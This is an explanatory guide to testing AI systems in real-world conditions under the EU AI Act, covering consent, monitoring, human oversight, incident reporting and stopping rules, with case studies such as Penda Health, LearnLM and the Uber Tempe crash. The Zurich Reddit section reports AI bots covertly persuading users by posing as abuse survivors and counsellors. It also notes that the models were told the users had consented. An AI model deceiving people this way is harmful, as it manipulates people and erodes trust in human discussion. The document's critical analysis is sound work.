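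The time limit makes slow or rare outcomes hard to measure. Suppose the start-up runs its recruitment test for the full year. With ten hires a month, split evenly between vacancies with and without the tool, each group will have 60 people. But only those hired in the first six months, 30 in each group, will have reached the six-month mark by the end. If about 80% of new employees normally stay that long, the estimated difference between the groups will have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Even if the start-up follows up everyone it hired during the year, the margin will be about 14 points. The MASAI trial took about 20 months just to enrol its participants, so a similar trial of an unreleased system would need many more screening sites to finish within Article 60's time limit.

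The limit exists because a longer test exposes more people to a system that has not yet been shown to meet the Act's requirements. At the logistics company, about 6,000 people would apply during the year. Without a limit, a provider could also keep an unfinished product in use indefinitely by calling it a test. The better solution for the start-up is to recruit more employers, since ten companies of the same size would reduce the 20-point margin to about 6. The start-up could also switch the tool off after a year and keep following the people already hired, as long as the plan and their consent cover this. Article 60 does not specify whether such follow-up counts towards the limit, so the start-up should settle this with the authority before the test begins.

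## Consent and the people who cannot be asked

Even with the authority's approval, the start-up cannot score anyone's application until that person has agreed to take part. Article 61 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, lists what it must tell them first, in concise, clear and understandable terms. For the recruitment test, this might be:

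| Article 61 requires | What the start-up could tell an applicant |
|---|---|
| The nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience | We want to know whether a scoring tool helps recruiters choose people who stay in the job. You will have one extra form to fill in. |
| The conditions, and how long the person will take part | A recruiter sees your score but makes the decision. If you are hired, we check after six months whether you still work here. |
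| The right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without loss or explanation | Saying no will not affect your application, and you can change your mind later. |
| How to have an output reversed or disregarded | Write to this address, and a recruiter who has not seen your score will read your application. |
| The test's EU identification number and a contact | The number, and the start-up's address and telephone number. |

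The start-up must date and document each consent and give the applicant a copy. The Act's definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, also requires consent to be unambiguous, so a sentence in the job portal's terms of use would hardly be enough. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers who need ethics review, sensibly allows participants in online studies to consent by clicking on a statement of consent, but not by simply continuing with the study.

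Agreeing to the test is separate from agreeing to the use of personal data. The start-up still needs a legal basis under data protection law for using that data.

### Withdrawal and deletion

An applicant who withdraws from the test can ask the start-up to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Withdrawing must not put them at a disadvantage. This takes some preparation, because a recruiter who has seen a low score cannot forget it. The logistics company could arrange for a second recruiter, who has not seen the scores, to read these applications.

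Withdrawal does not affect what the start-up has already done, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*. An average calculated last month can stand. The effect is less clear if the start-up has trained its model on the application, because deleting the file does not remove what the model learned from it. The easiest solution is not to train on subjects' data during the test.

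Deletion can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose the start-up surveys 200 applicants and 40 of them, or 20%, think the tool treated them unfairly. If half of those 40 withdraw and have their answers deleted, the figure falls to 20 out of 180, or 11%. The start-up should therefore count the withdrawals in each group and publish the numbers, which identify nobody.

Researchers often have to keep their data so that others can check the results. Under the University of Zurich's guide, participants can have their data deleted as long as someone can still link it to them. But researchers must keep the raw data behind a publication for at least ten years, so after publication participants can only have it irreversibly anonymised. An organiser who plans to keep data on these terms should tell people before they agree to take part.

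### When people are afraid to refuse

An applicant who needs the job may agree to the test because they fear that refusing will look uncooperative. The company can promise on the consent form that refusing won't hurt their chances, but the applicant may doubt this because the same company decides whom to hire.

*Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* describes how researchers handled the same problem with students learning English. A research assistant who had no part in grading collected the consent forms, and the instructor could not see identifiable research data until the final grades were in. All the students did the same coursework, but the research included only the work of those who consented.

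The start-up could copy part of this by collecting consent itself and not telling the recruiters who refused. But if every other application for a vacancy has a score, recruiters can infer that the applicant without one refused. The start-up would also have to withhold the scores of some randomly chosen applicants who consented, which slightly weakens the comparison between vacancies with and without the tool. The students' protection was also easier to arrange because they were only deciding whether researchers could use their work, whereas the applicants are deciding whether a tool may influence their chances of getting a job.

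Benefit claimants are in an even weaker position because they can't apply to a different welfare office. If the tool looks for faulty applications, they may expect that refusing to take part will trigger an investigation. People who have made false claims also have the most reason to refuse, so a test on volunteers would include unusually few false claims, and its results might not apply to ordinary applicants. An agency can consult claimants' representatives, as Amsterdam did over its welfare model, and may learn a lot about what could go wrong, but the representatives cannot consent for each claimant.

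### Police tests without consent

Article 60(4)(i) allows testing without consent only in law enforcement, and only if asking for consent would prevent the test. Even then, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the organiser must delete their personal data afterwards. An employer can't use this exception, and a welfare office probably can't either unless it is acting as a law enforcement authority.

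The exception also suggests that people who merely walk past a camera can count as subjects. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in a test, which leaves their status unclear. But the exception uses the term for people whom nobody has asked for consent, so the legislators seem to have thought that a person can participate without agreeing to. On that reading, a private company that tests a high-risk system on a crowd needs everyone's consent, which it could rarely get.

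Suppose a police force wants to test live facial recognition at a railway station. Article 5 of the Act bans most police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, and Article 60 does not override the bans, so the force must first establish that the test is allowed. If it is, the force could run the system silently, meaning that no officer would act on an alert. The system would scan everyone in the station, including volunteers whose photographs are on the watchlist. The Berlin and Nice trials used volunteers in this way, whereas police in London looked for people who were actually wanted.

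A silent run can plausibly meet the conditions, but this is open to dispute. Scanning people without their consent interferes with their privacy, and some lawyers would call that a negative effect in itself. If they are right, the exception is almost useless, because it exists for people who have not consented. The legislators probably meant consequences such as being stopped or put on a list, but the text does not specify this.

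A pilot in which officers act on the alerts can't reliably meet the conditions. If the system scans 50,000 people and wrongly matches one in 10,000, officers may stop five innocent people, and a police stop is clearly a negative effect. A correct match is also a problem because the person would not have been arrested that day without the test, though the police could argue that the arrest follows from the warrant. If officers ignore the alert, they may let a dangerous suspect board a train.

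So the exception allows the police to measure functional performance, such as how often the system recognises a volunteer, but leaves them hardly any room to measure operational effectiveness. They would have to arrest people to find out whether facial recognition leads to more useful arrests.

The duty to delete data protects people but makes the result harder to check. Once the images are gone, an outside expert cannot recount the false matches, and someone whom officers stopped by mistake loses evidence for a complaint. The force should have an independent person score the alerts before it deletes the images, and it should keep the anonymous totals. The exception does not require the police to tell people afterwards that they were in a test. After a test in a public station, the police could at least publish the dates.

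### Substitutes for consent

A company that tests a driverless car can't ask every pedestrian and cyclist the car passes for consent, so any protection they get has to come from elsewhere.

The simplest substitute for consent is notice. Testers can use a sign on the car or a letter to local residents to tell people that a test is happening and whom to call about it. Notice gives people little choice, though, since someone who lives on the route can't avoid it for six months.

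An opt-out gives a choice only to people who know about the test and can find the form. It works best where the organiser already deals with each person separately, as a clinic does. On a street it can defeat its own purpose, because a facial recognition system can skip people who object only by scanning everybody and storing the objectors' faces for comparison.

Community consultation can reveal problems that the organiser would have missed, such as a school whose pupils all cross the road at 3:15. It can also change the design if the organiser starts early enough. However, the people who attend may not be the ones at risk.

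An ethics committee can waive consent for research, usually on condition that the risk is minimal. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the tests she would apply. The study should carry only the sort of risk people face in daily life. No other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be important enough to justify going without consent. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask for consent, and let them withhold their data. If the research takes place in a community, such as a school, whoever is in charge there must also agree.

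The minimal-risk standard is hard to apply to something new. Everyday risk includes the risk of being hit by a car, so "no more than everyday risk" could permit a rather dangerous trial. A company that has never driven in a city also can't show that its risk is minimal, because that would take many millions of miles of driving. A committee therefore has to rely on limits, such as a low speed, that make serious harm unlikely whatever the software does.

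### Patients in a clinic randomised as a whole

In the British stethoscope trial, researchers randomised whole general practices. Patients could not choose which group their practice joined, and might not have known that there were groups. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (2012) is the main ethical guidance for such trials. It addresses the problem that researchers may randomise one set of people, treat another and measure a third.

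Under the statement, researchers who randomise clinics still need to ask the patients for consent. If they can't ask before randomising, they should ask as soon as possible afterwards, before the patient undergoes the intervention or any data collection. A committee may waive consent if the study would otherwise be infeasible and the risk is minimal. The head of a practice can give permission for the practice to take part, but cannot consent for its patients.

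In a trial of an AI stethoscope, the practice could get the device and each patient could ask the doctor to use an ordinary one. Refusals would dilute the measured effect a little, but they would also occur in real use. Refusing is harder when software runs in the background. If it reorders the waiting list, for example, one patient can't easily opt out, because the software has rearranged the queue for everyone.

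Telling patients about the other group may also change how they behave. *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* (2015), a response to the statement, suggests a modified form of consent if researchers can show that disclosing the randomisation would invalidate the trial. Patients would agree to the device and the data collection without hearing about the comparison. This is a reasonable compromise as long as researchers have to prove the problem, not just assert it.

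Researchers have not applied the rules very consistently. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) examined trials that randomise when each site starts. Among those that reported on patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it, and many of these gave no clear reason. Goldstein et al. (2025) found 24 gaps in the Ottawa Statement, including several on consent and on who may speak for a group. A planned update to the Statement had not appeared by January 2026.

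Neither the statement nor an ethics committee can override the AI Act. On a plain reading, Article 60 allows no waiver of consent outside law enforcement. A company testing an unreleased high-risk system on a whole clinic would therefore need each patient's consent, even if a committee thought the risk minimal.

### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change the minds of people who did not know they were arguing with it. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

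The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third was trained on past replies that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model chose the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content before it was posted from an account that looked like an ordinary user's.

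The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third version's 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they randomised which version answered a post, but not whether a person or an AI did. They also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts, which had since disappeared from the forum. Profiling the users, the most intrusive part of the test, made no detectable difference.

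Many of the replies relied on invented identities. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal, social or professional identity. The moderators said the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had read every comment before it was posted, so they must not have considered such lies harmful. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers had told the models that the users had given informed consent.

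The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), a university spokeswoman said the committee had called the study "exceptionally" challenging and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch found that this advice was not binding and that the researchers did not follow it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the team did not seek approval when it switched to personal profiles.

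No user exposed the experiment. Of the 34 accounts the team set up, 21 were soon shadow-banned, which hid their posts from everyone else, but the other 13 stayed active. The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the test had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April.

The moderators said they would have refused permission, though they had helped earlier researchers who asked first. They complained to the university and asked it to stop publication, arguing that a published paper would encourage others to experiment on the forum. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated but thought the researchers were well-meaning and right to worry about AI.

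The university at first defended the project, saying in a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the study produced important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After the public outcry, it promised stricter review and consultation with online communities, and the researchers decided not to publish. The guide the committee issued that September requires researchers to explain any deception immediately after collecting their data and to get written consent afterwards for covertly collected data, but it has no rule about consulting online communities.

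The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the test. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone may try to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI won't ask for consent either. This is a serious argument, and Hurst accepts that some questions can't be studied any other way. But it doesn't explain why the researchers didn't ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret. Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission and give users a chance to withdraw their data. She also thinks the invented trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen it.

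The harm also extended to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Individual consent forms don't cover this kind of damage, which is a good reason to involve whoever looks after the community.

A later experiment shows how much researchers can learn with consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people who had agreed that they might see persuasive content but didn't know the topic. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36.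 The covert effect was small mainly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the app, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

The Zurich team was right that artificial settings can give misleading results, but wrong to suggest that only an experiment without consent could correct them. The study by Velez and colleagues does not fully replace the Reddit test, because its participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. To study AI that poses as a human, researchers could ask a forum's members to agree in advance to some bots posting there over the following year, without telling them when or which accounts would be bots. Some members would become more suspicious, but the researchers could measure that.

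### Unannounced comparisons by companies

Companies routinely run A/B tests on users without asking them, for instance to compare two chatbots or two ways of ordering search results. Users have usually accepted terms of service that mention research or product improvement, but few have read them, and the terms don't describe any particular test.

The best-known dispute concerns a study that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative ones. The mood of the users' own posts then shifted very slightly to match their feeds. Critics objected that the company had tried to change people's emotions without telling them, and that some of those people might have been depressed. The journal later published an expression of concern that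 users had not consented or had a chance to opt out.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, replied that people were judging the experiment by a standard they don't apply to ordinary business. Facebook's software already decided which posts everyone saw, and nobody knew how that affected users' moods. Some people feared that friends' cheerful posts made users miserable. If a company may give an untested version to all its users, Meyer argued, it can't be worse to give it to half and find out what it does. The comparison exposes fewer people and may reveal a harm that would go unnoticed in a general release.

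Meyer and colleagues later showed how common the double standard is. One scenario in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) involves a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. People found it acceptable to print the list on every doctor's badge or to hang it on the wall, but many objected when the director tried each method on a random half of the patients to see which saved more lives.

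Meyer's argument works well for the hospital, because both methods are reasonable and the director does not know which is better. It has less force when the company could not properly give one of the versions to everyone. The Zurich researchers can't use it at all, because nobody was entitled to fill the forum with fake abuse survivors. Facebook's test falls in between. Neither feed was obviously worse than the usual one, but the researchers changed the feeds to see whether moods would shift, and they had no plan to look after anyone whose mood got worse.

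If releasing an untested version to everyone is as risky as testing it on half of users, perhaps companies should need a better reason to do either. Meyer is still right that banning comparisons while allowing untested releases would leave users worse off, because companies would expose more of them and learn less.

For small changes, such as the length of a chatbot's answers, asking each user for consent would achieve little except make everyone click another box. A company can instead publish a general description of the tests it runs, let people opt out of all of them, and report the results afterwards. If a test could affect someone's health, money or emotional state, these measures are not enough. The company should then ask for volunteers, even though they will differ somewhat from its other users.

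## Monitoring a test while it runs

Once a test is running, the organiser needs a record of what happened in each case, and someone has to read it early enough to act. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found a gap in its records after an infant died. The clinics had just introduced AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The infant had a fever, vomiting and low oxygen, and AI Consult had produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

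If the alerts never appeared, Penda had a software fault, but if the clinician read and dismissed them, it had a problem with training or trust, which would need a different remedy.

### What to record for each case

The start-up that is testing its recruitment tool at the logistics company would need at least the following:

| Record | In the recruitment test | What the organiser can't tell without it |
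|---|---|---|
| Input | The application exactly as the tool received it | Whether a bad score came from the tool or from a badly scanned CV |
| Software version | The model, its instructions and any cut-off score | Which applicants a faulty update affected |
| Output | The score, and whether and when it appeared on the recruiter's screen | Whether the recruiter could have used it |
| Human action | Whether the recruiter followed or overruled the score, how long that took, and why | Whether anyone was checking |
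| Outcome | Who got the job, and who still has it six months later | Whether the tool helped |
| Complaint | Who objected, to what, and what the company did about it | Which harms the other records fail to show |

All six records need the same case number. Complaints are the easiest to lose, because they tend to reach a different department. At Penda, any staff member can file a patient safety report, and customer service staff often do.

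If the start-up rents its model from another company, the model may change without notice. To detect changes, the start-up could run the same twenty invented applications through the tool every morning and check whether any scores have changed. It should also store names separately from the rest of the log, so that it's easier to delete someone's data if they withdraw.

### Early warnings

The most important outcome is often known too late to protect the people in the test. By the time the start-up knows whether the first people hired have stayed for six months, about 3,000 people will have applied. So it also needs measures that can change within days, such as how often recruiters overrule the tool, the average score for each age group, the share of files the tool can't read, and the number of complaints. For each measure, the organiser should decide beforehand what level requires action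 and who has to take it.

Penda's main early warning measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which AI Consult's final signal on any part of the visit was red. When a clinician corrected a problem, the software checked the notes again and the signal usually changed. A high rate therefore meant clinicians were not seeing the alerts, not reading them, or disagreeing with them.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians and ran it for the others without showing them its alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of serious warnings were left unresolved in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Without the second group for comparison, Penda might have assumed that clinicians were acting on most of the serious warnings.

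Penda's staff then watched clinicians in every clinic. They found that AI Consult had become slow because so many people were using it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, too late for a warning about the prescription to be much use. From March 2025, Penda coached clinicians and showed each of them their own rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

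The whole study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of these visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the following seven weeks, they made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, which was not a statistically significant difference.

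Ranking clinicians by an early warning measure can make the measure less reliable, because they may start writing notes to get better results from the software. Notes in the AI group did become longer. The physicians' ratings provide a partial check. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment signal ended red and 34% of those where it ended green, so that signal was a useful warning. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the signal's colour. But the physicians were reading the same notes, so some of the improvement they saw may have been in the notes rather than the care.

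A randomised trial followed at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

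This trial added no incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Ignored advice may help explain why patients did no better, but the earlier study had not found a clear benefit to patients either, even with its extensive coaching.

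### Three forms of human oversight

A person can approve each output before it takes effect, watch the system and step in when necessary, or review a sample of its work afterwards. The figures below are based on 500 applications a month and three minutes to check each one.

| Form of oversight | Work in the recruitment test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | 25 hours a month | Reviewers stop checking and approve everything |
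| Intervening when needed | Someone on watch whenever the tool is running | Attention drifts, or there is too little time to act |
| Reviewing a sample of 50 | 2.5 hours a month | The review misses rare errors and finds others too late |

### Approving every message: LearnLM

In May and June 2025, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, helped pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools with their maths. Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025) report in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that 17 qualified teachers supervised its chats with pupils. The teachers could approve, edit or replace each message, and were to send only what they would have been happy to send as their own. Of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted, they approved 74.4% unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji.

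The platform stored each draft, the tutor's decision and the final message, so the researchers could study why tutors stepped in. In 44% of edits, the tutor adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Another 20% of edits changed the tone.

After the trial, tutors reviewed the edited messages and found nothing harmful and five factual errors. The researchers divide these five by all 3,617 drafts to get an error rate of 0.1%. But the review left out any message with an error that a tutor had missed and approved unchanged, so the true rate could be higher. A second tutor could have checked a random sample of the messages approved unchanged. Finding no errors in 300 of them would have ruled out an error rate above about 1% among those messages.

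Organisers can also test the reviewers by adding some drafts with known mistakes. The software would have to block any that a tutor approved, so that no pupil received them. If tutors caught 18 out of 20, organisers would know the tutors were still reading, but also that some errors were getting past them.

The trial could not accurately measure the tutors' workload, because they switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching pupils directly in the same lesson. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils at once. This would make such a system affordable, but a tutor with five chats open has less time to check each draft.

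After a session with supervised LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66% of the time, compared with 61% after a session with a human tutor alone, although the difference could be due to chance. The result applies only to LearnLM with an experienced teacher checking every message.

### Watching and intervening: Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Its only operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

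| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
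| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Control passes to the operator | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving because that system's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them, and braking cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other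 three.

This left the operator as the last safeguard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. This operator had spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Supervisors can therefore become less attentive as the software improves.

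The evidence suggests a wider problem than one employee's misconduct. Uber's rules banned phones, but its infrequent checks of in-car video had already caught 18 operators breaking that rule in less than a year. The NTSB also cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industry showing that people are generally very poor at watching for failures in automated systems. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

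When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, kept the factory-fitted emergency braking on and tested at no more than 25 mph. These are better safeguards than an instruction to pay attention, but no operator can reliably correct a mistake that leaves one second to react. Intervention suits slower interactions, such as AMIE's text chats.

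### Reviewing a sample afterwards

Sampling costs the least, but it offers people the weakest protection because the output has already taken effect by the time a reviewer checks it. It can also easily miss rare errors. Suppose six of the 6,000 applications in a year-long recruitment test receive a seriously wrong score. A reviewer who checks 300 at random has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

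The reviewer can improve the chance of finding errors by also checking the cases most likely to be wrong, such as complaints, very low scores and decisions a recruiter overruled. The organiser should count these cases separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how common errors are.

Uber usually reviewed an operator's video only after someone had reported that operator, rather than checking a random sample. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever looked at her recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a reward for her performance a few months before the crash.

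A sensible plan combines the three forms. Besides having a recruiter approve every rejection, the start-up could give someone the power to switch the tool off, and have an outsider review 50 decisions a month to check whether the recruiter is still paying attention.

### Why the team should not be its only judge

The people running a test usually want it to succeed, and they get used to its faults. At Uber, the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars on the road and deciding whether they were safe enough. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department.

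The first Penda study had a similar weakness. Penda was testing its own tool, AI Consult, which ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. The physicians were not told which group each visit came from, which was a good precaution, but the two organisations still chose what to measure and how to present it. Penda's own quality team reviewed the 12 patient safety reports and concluded that AI Consult's advice had not actively caused harm in any of the cases.

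The later trial separated these roles much more clearly. Research assistants from outside Penda phoned the patients without knowing which group they were in. Two doctors from an independent panel of six then judged each possible treatment failure, also without knowing the group, and a third decided if they could not agree. Penda's internal reviews did not influence these judgements.

The trial also had a data and safety monitoring board, made up of outsiders who review a study's results while it is still running. Its members looked at the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The investigators had to report every death and other serious adverse event to the board, the ethics committees and the trial's sponsor within 48 hours of learning about it. There were 33 such events, including six deaths, and the independent review linked none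 of them to AI Consult. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

Independence is a matter of degree. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda, and the board could only recommend a pause. Public accounts of a trial can also favour good news. The University of Birmingham, which had helped to run the trial, used the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That improvement was a secondary result, though the university reported in the line below the headline that patient outcomes did not differ significantly.

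A start-up that can't afford a full monitoring board can still give one qualified outsider direct access to the logs, the authority to pause the test, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

### Reporting serious incidents

A provider testing under Article 60 of the AI Act must report serious incidents by the deadlines in Article 73. Under the 2024 text of that article, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days and a suspected link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the provider doesn't have all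 the facts in time, it can send an incomplete report first.

The reporting deadline can also run from when the deployer learns of the incident. If a manager at the logistics company discovers that the tool has been discriminating against older applicants but takes two weeks to tell the start-up, the start-up may have one day left to report it. Their agreement should require the company to tell the start-up about such incidents within a day. The Penda trial's 48-hour rule is a better model than the legal maximum, partly because investigators had to report before anyone had decided whether AI Consult was to blame.

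Besides reporting, the provider must take immediate measures to limit the harm. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. Suppose an update makes the recruitment tool give low scores to everyone over 55. The start-up could go back to the previous version, use the log to find every application the faulty version had scored, and ask recruiters to reread them. If it doesn't know what caused the problem, it should switch the tool off. Uber stopped its road tests in every city the day after the Tempe crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state.

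The start-up should save a copy of the faulty version before repairing the system. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, but the investigation must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until the provider has informed the authorities.

A provider that ends a test after a serious incident must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system. For the recruitment tool, this would mean cutting off the logistics company's access, removing any copies, and making sure recruiters stop using any scores they saved in a spreadsheet. This is much easier to arrange before the test than during an emergency.

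The legal duty covers incidents that have led to serious harm, but organisers should also record near misses. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks while the cars were driving themselves. Uber trained its operators to expect this, but its software made no allowance for such pedestrians. A rule like Article 73 would not have required Uber to report any of those encounters before the Tempe crash, provided nobody was seriously hurt.

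## Rules for stopping a test

The organiser should decide before the test which results will stop it, because a team that has spent two years on a system can explain away almost any bad result. Suppose a clinic tests an AI phone assistant that decides how soon callers need an appointment. In the first month, four patients who needed care the same day have to wait. The team points out that one caller mumbled, another had a rare condition, and two rang during a software update. Each explanation may be true, but some future callers will also mumble, and the team wouldn't have looked so hard for reasons to disregard four good results.

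Researchers have often run trials without a rule for stopping them. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) described a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had analysed their results while still running. Among the 38 trials with answers to a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Repeated looks at the data

The usual 5% significance level keeps the risk of a false finding at 5% only if researchers analyse the data once. Pocock calculated that if they apply the 5% level at every analysis, the risk rises to 8% with two analyses, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. It rises by less than 5 percentage points per analysis because each analysis includes the data from earlier ones.

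One of his examples is a trial that compared two drug combinations for lymphoma. In January 1973, tumours had shrunk in 5 of 11 patients taking three drugs and 3 of 14 taking two. By November, the two groups had similar response rates. In October 1974, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients taking three drugs and 23 of 67 taking two. That difference would have been significant in a single planned analysis, but this was the last of five analyses, so the result was interesting but inconclusive.

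Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant with 142 people in each, but it became significant with 143, when 45 people had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a gap of 11 percentage points. By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 people, but this was only 4.5 percentage points and no longer significant. A company that watches an A/B test on a live dashboard and stops when the result turns significant will often stop on a chance gap like this one.

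### Limits for several looks

Organisers can look at the results several times and still keep the overall risk of a false finding close to 5% if they demand stronger evidence at each look. This table shows three common sets of limits for five evenly spaced looks. The limits apply to the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system has no effect. The organiser may declare a difference only if the p-value is below the limit for that look.

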